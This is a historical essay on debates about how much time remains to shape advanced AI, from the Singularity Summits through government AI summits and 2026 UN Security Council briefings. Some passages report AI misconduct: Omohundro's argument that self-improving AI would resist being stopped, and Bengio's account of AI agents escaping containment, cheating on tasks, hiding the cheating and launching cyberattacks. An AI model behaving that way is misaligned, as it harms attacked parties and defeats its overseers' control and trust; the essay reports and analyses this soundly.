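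Other speakers had much shorter timelines than Brooks. Peter Voss, who ran the company Adaptive AI, expected AIs "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five, and Kurzweil expected them before 2030. Thiel had said in the publicity that AI was taking longer than many people had expected, but also that anyone who saw nothing important going on was "living in a fantasy". In his talk he treated the Singularity as an investment problem. According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he argued that the only real choice was to bet on it succeeding wildly and not on humanity being doomed. Presumably nobody could collect on the second bet, so investors would have little reason to price in the danger even if they believed in it.

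An audience member wrote in the blog post *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) that there was no general agreement about whether or when a singularity would happen, whether it would help or harm people, or even what the word meant.

### Who should decide

Emerson had not explained who "we" were. Three speakers in San Francisco offered answers, and none thought a small group of scientists should decide.

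The forecaster Paul Saffo gave artists and poets part of the responsibility. He read out Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", the only piece he could find that showed a world run by computers in a good light. According to the Long Now Foundation's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, he warned that if people can only imagine an awful future with technology, they will get one. It's unclear how this would work. Frightening stories may also lead people to take precautions, and Saffo's claim would need some evidence that hopeful fiction produces better machines.

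IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) reports that the futurist Jamais Cascio argued for open-sourcing the development of AI beyond the human level. Another speaker, J. Storrs Hall, compared AI to corporations, which the economist Robin Hanson had described to him as superhuman psychopaths that people already live alongside. Hall thought that transparency, such as outside audits, helps to restrain corporations, and that people would likewise have more reason to trust an AI if many outsiders had inspected its source code. Openness would spread influence over AI widely, but it would also give the code to anyone who wanted to misuse it or leave out the safeguards, and nobody could take it back.

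James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wanted governments and the public to decide. In Hughes (2007), *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the text of his talk, he agreed that machine minds beyond the human level were very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. But he thought that the people around the Singularity Institute had inherited habits of mind from religious movements that expect the end of the world. He said they admitted that a catastrophe was possible but still wanted to go "full speed ahead", confident that a friendly machine would save everybody. He argued that worrying about nuclear war is rational if it leads to arms control and diplomacy, but that such worry becomes magical thinking when people rely on "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to solve all the world's problems.

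Hughes wanted people who worried about AI to talk to the officials and companies already dealing with threats such as the Storm worm, a malicious program that had by then infected up to two million machines and that attacked researchers who tried to examine it. He cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which about 40 countries agreed to restrict trade in supercomputers and some software, as evidence that international controls were possible. He also suggested requiring licences for powerful AI, and perhaps allowing only governments to own the most dangerous systems. He raised the possibility of a ban, remarking that there may be situations in which it is not "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

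Bailey was not persuaded. He wrote that governments can be dangerous owners too, and that nobody can permanently stop people from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope that the Singularity Institute would create friendly AI first. His conclusion depends heavily on the premise about secrecy. If a determined group can hide the project from every government, a ban only affects who wins the race. But if the project needs large and visible resources, Hughes's controls could gain years that would be lost in the race Bailey recommended.

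Yudkowsky argued that even well-meaning builders shouldn't simply write their own values into a machine. He asked the audience to imagine that the ancient Greeks had done so. Their machine would surely have prevented a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. So advanced AI could also turn out badly if someone locked in values too early, before later generations could correct them.

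### Goertzel's ten years

Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research and the founder of an AI company called Novamente, wanted people to build advanced AI quickly. He was not on the programme at Stanford in 2006, but that year he gave a talk elsewhere called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". For the San Francisco summit in September 2007 he renamed it "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In New York in October 2009 he told the audience that there were seven years left, according to a live report in the American journal The New Atlantis (2009). All three countdowns end in the same year, 2016.

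The condition in the longer title matters because Goertzel's ten years were closer to a project plan than to a forecast. Early in 2007, in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft can't tell how long its next version of Windows will take. He proposed combining several AI techniques, each suited to a different kind of memory, in one system whose parts would help one another. The system would begin as a virtual baby or pet in an online world such as Second Life, where people would play with it and teach it. In New York he ended by saying that people could help bring about the Singularity by providing the money and C++ programmers he needed.

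Emerson treats the event that will end the available time as something that will happen to "us", and says people have to use the time before it well. Goertzel says the event will come sooner if people work harder. His own programmers would then be leaving less time for anyone who wanted to think longer about safety, unless teaching the machine like a child turned out to be the safety work. Bailey raised a problem with that approach in 2007, when he asked what would happen if an AI baby became superintelligent with the emotional stability of a teenage boy. The institute employed Goertzel while it was telling the public that the leverage was temporary, so it hadn't yet settled whether hurrying to build AI was compatible with hurrying to make it safe.

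### A different message in 2008

The 2008 summit took place on 25 October in a smaller theatre in San Jose. Yudkowsky warned readers in the announcement that registration cost "actual money this year", because the earlier summits had succeeded with the media but not at raising funds. Donors including Thiel promised to give two dollars for every dollar people paid to register.

The organisers also changed how they described the summit's purpose. In 2007 they spoke of a window of opportunity. In 2008 they said they wanted to build a "visionary community" for dialogue and action on "complex, long-term issues that may transform the world". Their July 2009 press release used almost the same wording, but described the issues as already "transforming the world" (Singularity Summit, 2009). The phrase "long-term issues" did not imply that time was short. The new wording suited a broader programme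 and may also have appealed more to sponsors.

At the summit in San Jose, Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, thought that the gap between human and machine intelligence would close by 2050. John Horgan, a science journalist, debated Kurzweil. *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), a report by an audience member, describes how Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, expected robots to take over the work of shop assistants, drivers and teachers. The economist James Miller asked how people would behave once they believed that a transformed world with much longer lives was 20 or 30 years away. He predicted that many would take far more care to stay alive until then, and that interest in freezing bodies for later revival would boom. These people would have an urgent personal reason to survive until the change came, even if they could not influence how the technology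 turned out.

### Salamon's argument, New York, 2009

More than 800 people attended the fourth summit, at the 92nd Street Y in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. A weekend ticket cost 498 dollars (Myers 2009, in *Machine Intelligence*), about ten times the price in San Francisco two years before. Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the institute's research staff, gave the first talk after the introduction. She argued for immediate action but gave no dates.

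A rough transcript of the talk survives as Salamon's *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She began by listing what nobody knew about future AI: when it would arrive, who would build it, what precautions they would take, and whether it would come as a shock. So she looked for features that would appear however AI was developed. As an analogy, she suggested that if evolution ran again from the start, the animals would be different, but many would probably still have eyes and ways of storing energy. She made four claims of this general kind.

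**Intelligence can radically transform the world.** Salamon compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever. She argued that the world as it is now is unlikely to be the best possible one for any agent's goals, and that a smarter agent is better at finding and making improvements. People changed the planet for this reason, starting with stone tools. A machine that controlled only the pixels on a screen could persuade people to carry out physical tasks for it. For most long-term goals, an intelligent enough system would also do best to start by building a more intelligent one. The world would then change faster than people can think, so she said that "the time to think about shaping the intelligence explosion is now".

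**The explosion may be sudden.** Evolution works over millions of years and human culture over thousands of years or less, so the pace of change has sped up before. She expected it to do so again mostly because of the advantages of software. The first digital mind might be hard to make, but it could then be copied. If it could run on an ordinary computer, its copies could run on the billions that already existed, and could earn money or do AI research. Raising and educating a human takes twenty years and a lot of labour, with unpredictable results. A programmer could alter a digital mind, test it within minutes and keep the changes that worked, and each improvement would help with the next.

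**An uncontrolled explosion would destroy almost everything people care about.** Most ways of rearranging a human body, or the air and food it depends on, would kill the person. An AI without the goal of keeping people alive would probably find a better use for the same matter. Salamon answered the objection that AIs would want humans as trading partners by saying that a superintelligence could design better ones. She also doubted that AIs would ignore people as people ignore ants, because humans have left less and less of the world alone as they have found more uses for it. In the transcript, she says the explosion "would" kill us in her opening list but "could" kill us when she discusses the point in detail, so it's unclear how certain she meant to sound.

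**A controlled explosion could save us.** She argued that nobody can steer the process once it has started, just as nobody can control an atomic bomb halfway through exploding, so people have to choose beforehand which kind of explosion to set off. In her view, they need to design a mind that they can predict and that reliably wants what they want, and they would have to get it right the first time. They don't need to predict how every possible mind would behave. She suggested that researchers could start with moral psychology, the theory of prediction and the study of how humans make decisions.

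Two journalists understood her in much the same way. In press extracts that Andy Ross collected in *Singularity Summit 2009*, Stuart Fox of *Popular Science* writes that she wanted people to start building helpful aims into the basic architecture of AI now, and Bailey reports her view that nobody can control an intelligence explosion once it begins.

Her argument can do without a date because of how the claims fit together. If people have to finish the work before the explosion starts, and it may start without warning, then they have no later signal to wait for. But it does need some assumptions about time. Let T be the number of years until the explosion begins, and suppose that the preparatory work takes W years. People who start now will finish in year W, and people who wait d years first will finish in year W + d. The delay makes a difference only if the explosion falls between those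 two dates, so it lowers their chance of being ready by

P(W < T < W + d)

If the work takes 20 years, and the intelligence explosion is equally likely to begin in any of the next 100, people who start now have an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time. A ten-year delay reduces that to 70 per cent. If the explosion were certain not to begin for a century, the same delay would make no difference. Salamon's argument therefore depends on the explosion being reasonably likely to come soon, compared with how long the work takes. She estimated neither how likely that is nor how long the work would take.

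The second claim is the main reason to treat the danger as urgent. In a soft takeoff like the one Vinge described, the first and third claims might still be true, but much of the safety work could wait. Critics later attacked the second claim in particular. She supported it with a list of ways things might go fast and gave no measurements, though she only needed to show a real chance of a sudden takeoff, not forecast one.

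Strictly, her argument requires that nobody can correct the process once it is under way. Suddenness is one reason to believe this, but people might also lose control slowly, if each new system was so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off, or if the systems learned to resist correction. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who advised the institute, had given some support for the second possibility at the 2007 summit. He argued that self-improving AIs would behave like ideally rational economic agents, with drives to use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and be creative. The drive to protect themselves could make such systems hard to stop even if they weren't fast.

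### Other views in New York

Several speakers that weekend disagreed with at least one of Salamon's claims. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, expected AI to come from searching through all possible programs, and he wasn't worried that it would immediately threaten humanity. In Fox's version of the argument, such a program exists only to find new knowledge, and killing people wouldn't help it do that. Salamon's third claim offers a reply, which is that a program that tried to gain as much knowledge as possible could use the planet's matter to build more computers. Who is right depends on whether the program pursues a goal without limit or just runs a search and stops.

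Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described another way the outcome could become fixed, which requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a hostile machine. He thought that engineers would have to base the first AIs on the human brain, perhaps by copying a particular person's, and that this might be only 20 years away. If that software then spread everywhere, elements of one test subject's personality could be locked into all later AI. The chance to shape AI would end when everyone adopted the same first product, and the people who chose the test subject would have the leverage.

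The philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping some control for longer by evolving AI inside a "leak-proof" simulated world, so that people could decide what went in and the minds inside would not discover them too early. Salamon's example of the pixels on a screen shows the weakness of this plan, since people who look at the simulation to learn from it are already letting information out.

Thiel listed seven scenarios and asked for a show of hands on each, and The New Atlantis estimated how many people were worried. Perhaps 10 per cent raised their hands for robots killing humans, which was Salamon's fear, and 30 per cent for a runaway accident or attack with biotechnology. Another 30 per cent, to laughter and applause, raised theirs for the Singularity taking too long to happen. Thiel thought that this last scenario was perhaps the most dangerous, though people rarely discussed it. Decades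 earlier, he pointed out, Americans had expected their wages to skyrocket. Barrat attributes a similar fear to I. J. Good, that people will suffer if the machine is not built. Thiel himself had paid for a good part of the institute's work on safe AI.

### The last three summits, 2010 to 2012

By 2010, AI was only one of the summit's subjects. That year's programme, in San Francisco, included talks on regenerating mice, intelligent parrots and the future of energy. Demis Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Shane Legg on how to measure intelligence in any kind of system. They co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year.

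At the 2011 summit in New York, IBM's David Ferrucci spoke about Watson, the program that had just beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and so did Ken Jennings, one of those champions. The economist Tyler Cowen debated what he called the Great Stagnation with Michael Vassar of the institute. Cowen's thesis was that the flow of easy improvements to American living standards had slowed since the 1970s, which fits Thiel's 2009 remark about the wages Americans had once expected. Yudkowsky, who had given an introductory talk in 2007, presented open problems in Friendly AI.

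The last summit took place in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman appeared, and Temple Grandin spoke about how people think differently. Fewer than half of the 17 items on MIRI's list for that year are clearly about AI. Some of those addressed the questions behind the window claim. Stuart Armstrong spoke on how people predict AI, Vernor Vinge on first movers, and Melanie Mitchell on the "barrier of meaning", which she thought AI had yet to overcome.

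In December 2012 the institute sold the summit, along with the Singularity Institute name and web address, to Singularity University, a Californian company that ran courses on new technology and had helped produce the conference. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It stopped running large public events and began holding small workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists, on questions such as how a program could justifiably rely on a more capable successor that it had designed.

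## From research conferences to government summits, 2009 to 2026

While the Singularity Summits were filling theatres, the professional association of AI researchers discussed the subject itself and reached a much calmer view. Over the next seventeen years, heads of government and company executives took over much of the discussion from computer scientists. Most of them thought acting early was important, but they disagreed about what to do, and the governments that signed declarations never gave a date after which it would be too late.

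### The AAAI panel at Asilomar, 2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the robot car Stanley.

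The AAAI panel met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together in the laboratory. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that they had chosen the site partly for this association, but that the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced fast, recent developments and met during a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and people in the field openly called its pace somewhat disappointing.

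The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Some members thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film as examples. One subgroup wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to draw attention back to shorter-term problems. The interim report came out in August 2009. Two months later, Salamon told her audience in New York that now was the time to think about shaping the explosion.

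The panel thought AI researchers could influence such things as privacy, legal liability and how machines hand control back to people, and would not soon lose that influence. The one threat it wanted to prepare for early was that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI in malware that studied people and then secretly acted against them. Members knew of no such attempt, but they wanted defensive research to start before there was evidence of one. Salamon reasoned similarly about a danger the panel thought unlikely.

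Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's scepticism without giving a probability or much of the reasoning. Some members said researchers needed to define "intelligence explosion" better, and it is hard to be sure that something is unlikely before defining it. The panel seems to have been calm mainly because the field had progressed slowly, which would be a good guide to the future only if the pace stayed the same.

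In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has put online, Selman summed up the mood of 2009 as "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. The self-driving car Stanley had driven "blind" in 2005. Researchers had long had methods for reasoning and planning, but had designed them assuming that something else would supply the perception, and now they could connect the two. Selman admitted that researchers hadn't predicted this advance. The core ideas about neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime.

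Some of the best-informed people in the field had been calm because progress was slow, but within five years progress was no longer slow. This doesn't make an intelligence explosion any more likely than the panel thought.

Selman also explained why AI researchers couldn't simply copy the biologists. The biologists' experiments in the 1970s had put them and the public at immediate risk, and physical containment dealt with much of the danger. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he thought they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because driverless cars and automated trading use them too. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate module that monitors a running system.

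Horvitz took the panel's work in another direction with a new study planned to last a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the study back to the panel. Such a plan makes sense only if people will still be able to use the findings decades from now, although the study's early volumes could conclude that time is short.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. Its founders included the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The conference led to an open letter, whose early signatories included Horvitz and Selman. The signatories thought progress had made it "timely" to study how to make AI beneficial as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research questions, such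 as how to verify that a system meets its specification and how people could keep control of it once it was running.

Elon Musk gave ten million dollars for AI safety research, and the institute awarded about seven million of it to 37 projects that summer. By then the people who could influence advanced AI were AI researchers and anyone willing to fund them, and the task was to do the safety research before advanced capabilities were developed.

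The institute later said its reason for starting at once was that the safety research might take decades and most of the researchers at the meeting had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. This is Salamon's argument with rough numbers added. If the work takes 30 years and human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2015 and 2060, people who start in 2015 have a 33 per cent chance of finishing first, and waiting ten years reduces that to 11 per cent. Someone could therefore think the work was urgent without believing that human-level AI was near.

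The calculation assumes that early work will apply to the systems that eventually arrive. Selman's account of neural networks is a reason for caution about this assumption, because a safety researcher who started in 2005 might well have spent ten years on methods the field was about to abandon.

### Asilomar again, 2017

In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the conference centre that AAAI had used. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants.

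In one principle, the participants wrote that since there was no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The 2009 panel had been sceptical on this question. In another principle, they called for strict safety and control measures on AI that could improve or copy itself rapidly. They wanted developers to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion, but didn't claim that one was likely.

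They also asked the teams developing AI to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. In Puerto Rico the worry had been that the research would take too long. Now there was also a worry that developers might have the research and still not use it because a competitor was close behind. The competing developers themselves needed to act, and one developer's restraint would help only if the others also held back.

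The principles contain no dates, so a developer could endorse all 23 whether it expected superintelligence in five years or in a hundred. They also include no means of enforcement, and nobody was responsible for deciding when a system had become self-improving enough to need the strict measures.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Governments took up the subject after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited other governments and the leading companies to a summit on AI safety, held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good had worked as a codebreaker.

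Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They wrote that it was "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and how to address them, because AI was changing at a rapid and uncertain rate. In a recorded message for the summit's opening, King Charles called on people to tackle the risks "with a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength".

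Governments now said they could influence how AI developed, though they also wrote that the companies developing the most advanced AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. The work they called urgent was mostly learning more about AI, which Hofstadter had also asked for at Stanford in 2006. Governments could do much more about this than he could, and at Bletchley they commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, to lead an international scientific report on the subject. The interim version appeared just before the next summit and recorded that experts disagreed about how plausible it was that people would lose control of AI.

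The declaration does not name an event after which it would be too late to act. The practical arrangements imply one, because several companies agreed that governments could test new models before release. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute to do this testing. Under this arrangement, each model has its own window for action, which closes when the company releases it, just as each machine had its own window for Wiener. But testing before release is too late if the model can already do harm inside the company.

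### Seoul, 2024

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), warned the opening session that "we cannot sleepwalk into a dystopian future" in which a few people, or algorithms beyond human understanding, control the power of AI. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

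The more important document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. They promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to publish all this before the next summit, in France. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

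No earlier meeting had produced anything as close to a complete window claim. The companies had to act before a model crossed a threshold, and they had to publish their plans by February 2025. However, that date was only a deadline for documents, and nobody claimed that companies would be unable to act after it. Not all of the sixteen companies met it. Each company could also choose its own thresholds, and the only penalty for ignoring them was embarrassment.

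### Paris, 2025

The French government named the third meeting, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI. Safety was now one of several subjects, along with jobs, energy use and access to the technology.

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said more bluntly that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the subject of the conference "a couple of years ago". He warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and said that the United States meant to keep its lead.

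Emerson used "opportunity" in 2007 to mean the chance to influence how AI turns out, while Vance used it to mean new products, better jobs and national advantage. Vance's opportunity can also run out, if a rival country gets too far ahead or regulators hold the industry back. On this view, companies and their governments have to hurry to build AI. Someone who agreed with Vance and someone who agreed with Salamon could therefore both say that time was short but give opposite advice.

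The British government changed its approach too. In January 2025 it published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of the Bletchley summit. A few days after the Paris meeting, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on the harder questions of national security. By this account, Britain wanted more attention to some of the dangers, which was not Vance's complaint.

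Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" for governments to prepare. "Time is short", he wrote, and he expected AI systems to be like a new country of highly intelligent people appearing in the world, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to give more attention to security risks and economic disruption, and he wanted democracies to stay ahead. So he accepted part of Vance's case for building quickly and most of the case for hurrying with safety. The two can conflict when a safety measure slows one side but not its rival.

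### The Security Council, September 2025

Seven months later, Guterres made the claim to the UN Security Council in almost its original form. "The window is closing to shape AI – for peace, for justice, for humanity", he said, according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

Guterres was more specific about what should be done than about how long governments had to do it. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he wanted a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and he wanted humans to make every decision about using nuclear weapons. He also called for all nations to have space to shape the future of AI, which would require training, infrastructure and more varied data. He didn't name an event that would make any of this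 impossible. Bengio told the same meeting that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, but this forecast doesn't include a date by which governments would lose the power to regulate it.

The American representative rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies and described "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endangered progress. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was worried about control by companies instead. She said that a handful of companies in a few countries were building the most advanced models, which narrowed who gets to shape the technology. She proposed designing smaller models that learn from much less data, so that more people could build them. If researchers succeeded, the number of people with influence over AI would grow again.

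### New Delhi, 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India saw fortune in AI where others saw fear. Close to ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The signatories described AI as an inflection point and agreed that present choices would shape the world of later generations. Most of their commitments were voluntary and concerned wider access to the technology and its benefits, which may have made the declaration easier to sign.

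The company heads expected much shorter timelines. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people. Amodei expected AI to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. If they were right, voluntary cooperation between nearly ninety governments would barely have begun when the technology arrived.

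Guterres told the summit that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires". Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

### Countries outside the leading group

Most of the countries at New Delhi may never have had much leverage to lose. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) argues that African governments do have some and are letting it go. A few governments and companies are now setting up the institutions, standards and infrastructure for advanced AI. These are difficult to change once established, so countries that take part early are more likely to influence them. This window would close gradually, with every contract and technical standard, and it could close before anyone builds a superintelligence, or even if nobody ever does.

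The study examined 35 speeches and other public statements from ten states and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of thirteen countries, to find out what African governments consider important. It separated "proximate" safety, which covers present harms such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. All thirteen strategies placed high emphasis on economic development. Two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, were rated high for attention to safety, and six were rated low. When governments wrote about safety, they nearly always meant the proximate kind.

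Africa also accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan add that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ.

Iluobe and Selvan borrow an epigraph from Abiy Ahmed, the Ethiopian prime minister: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Abiy is also worried about running out of time, but his concern is closer to Vance's, since he fears that Ethiopia will be slow to use AI. A government that hurries to adopt AI may sign long agreements with foreign suppliers and so lose the chance to bargain that Iluobe and Selvan want it to keep.

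One objection is that a country without reliable electricity has more urgent things to do than negotiate about superintelligence. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said something close to this in 2025. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and dependence on foreign systems are present problems, and that a government doesn't always have to choose between safety and growth. Their reply is convincing for the proximate risks but less so for the structural ones, over which an African government may have little influence whatever it does. Falling leverage is a reason to pursue AI diplomacy this year rather than in ten years, but not yet a reason to put it ahead of building power stations.

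Their evidence also shows only what governments say, not whether taking part early helps them. A country can take part in a meeting and still have to accept rules that suit whoever owns the chips and the models. The case for acting early looks stronger for infrastructure, where a government decides for itself what to buy and on what terms, and then has to live with the result.

African ministers had already raised some of this at the Security Council in 2025. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity for storing and processing data. He said the continent would not become "a lab rat" for testing the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else.

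### Company heads at the Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, but this time speakers could point to things that had already happened.

A year earlier, Bengio had told the council what AI might be able to do in five to ten years. Now, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that in recent months AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. OpenAI's agents had carried out one such attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly,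 we defended ourselves with AI" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He said that his company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The AAAI panel had wanted research on malicious AI before there was any evidence of it, but it had been thinking of criminals and hostile governments, whereas nobody had ordered this attack.

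Bengio also said that there was still time to change course but that people had to act now, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He argued that the companies had chosen to race each other and that the race was not inevitable. If so, they can also choose to stop, and they still have leverage. Companies usually answer that none of them can risk stopping alone, and the 2017 principles already faced the same problem.

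Amodei asked governments for four things, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

- agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify what developers claim;
- international reporting of serious incidents.

Much of this list would have been familiar to attendees of the Bletchley summit. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments had to shape them. Both men were asking governments to exercise a power that had so far rested mostly with the men's own companies. Days earlier, Karpf (2026) had objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't design its own rules.

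The American government was no more willing than before to accept international control of AI. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the previous day that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Kratsios told the council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and wanted each government to build its own expertise. His advice addresses the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early on, which is only half of Collingridge's dilemma. The other half is that control becomes harder with time, so his advice is safe only if governments learn enough about AI before they lose the ability to control it.

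### The US-China dialogue

Trump was more open to an agreement with China. He received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the day after the council met. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

The Americans call it a dialogue on "super intelligence", but Trump uses that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in general. The name doesn't mean that the two governments expect machines far beyond the best humans. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

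In the autumn it was still unclear how such a channel might work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be a reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to count. A reporting requirement could be awkward for Trump, who has argued that the United States needs no new regulations specific to AI.

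A hotline is meant to gain hours during a crisis, so that one government doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. Even if it worked well, it could leave the long-run outcome as open as before, though it might help indirectly if the two governments got used to sharing information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

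In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement appears to cover much more, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list that a machine has drawn up.

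Neither side announced a major breakthrough at Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to the technology behind advanced AI. The talks also depend heavily on two people. Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump had about two years left in office. Those years may be a policy window in Kingdon's sense, since later presidents could reopen the talks, unless AI has changed too much by then for the same agreement to be useful.

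At the start of December 2026 the two men expected to meet again that month, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of that presidency. Switzerland had offered to host a summit in Geneva in 2027, the next in the series that began at Bletchley.

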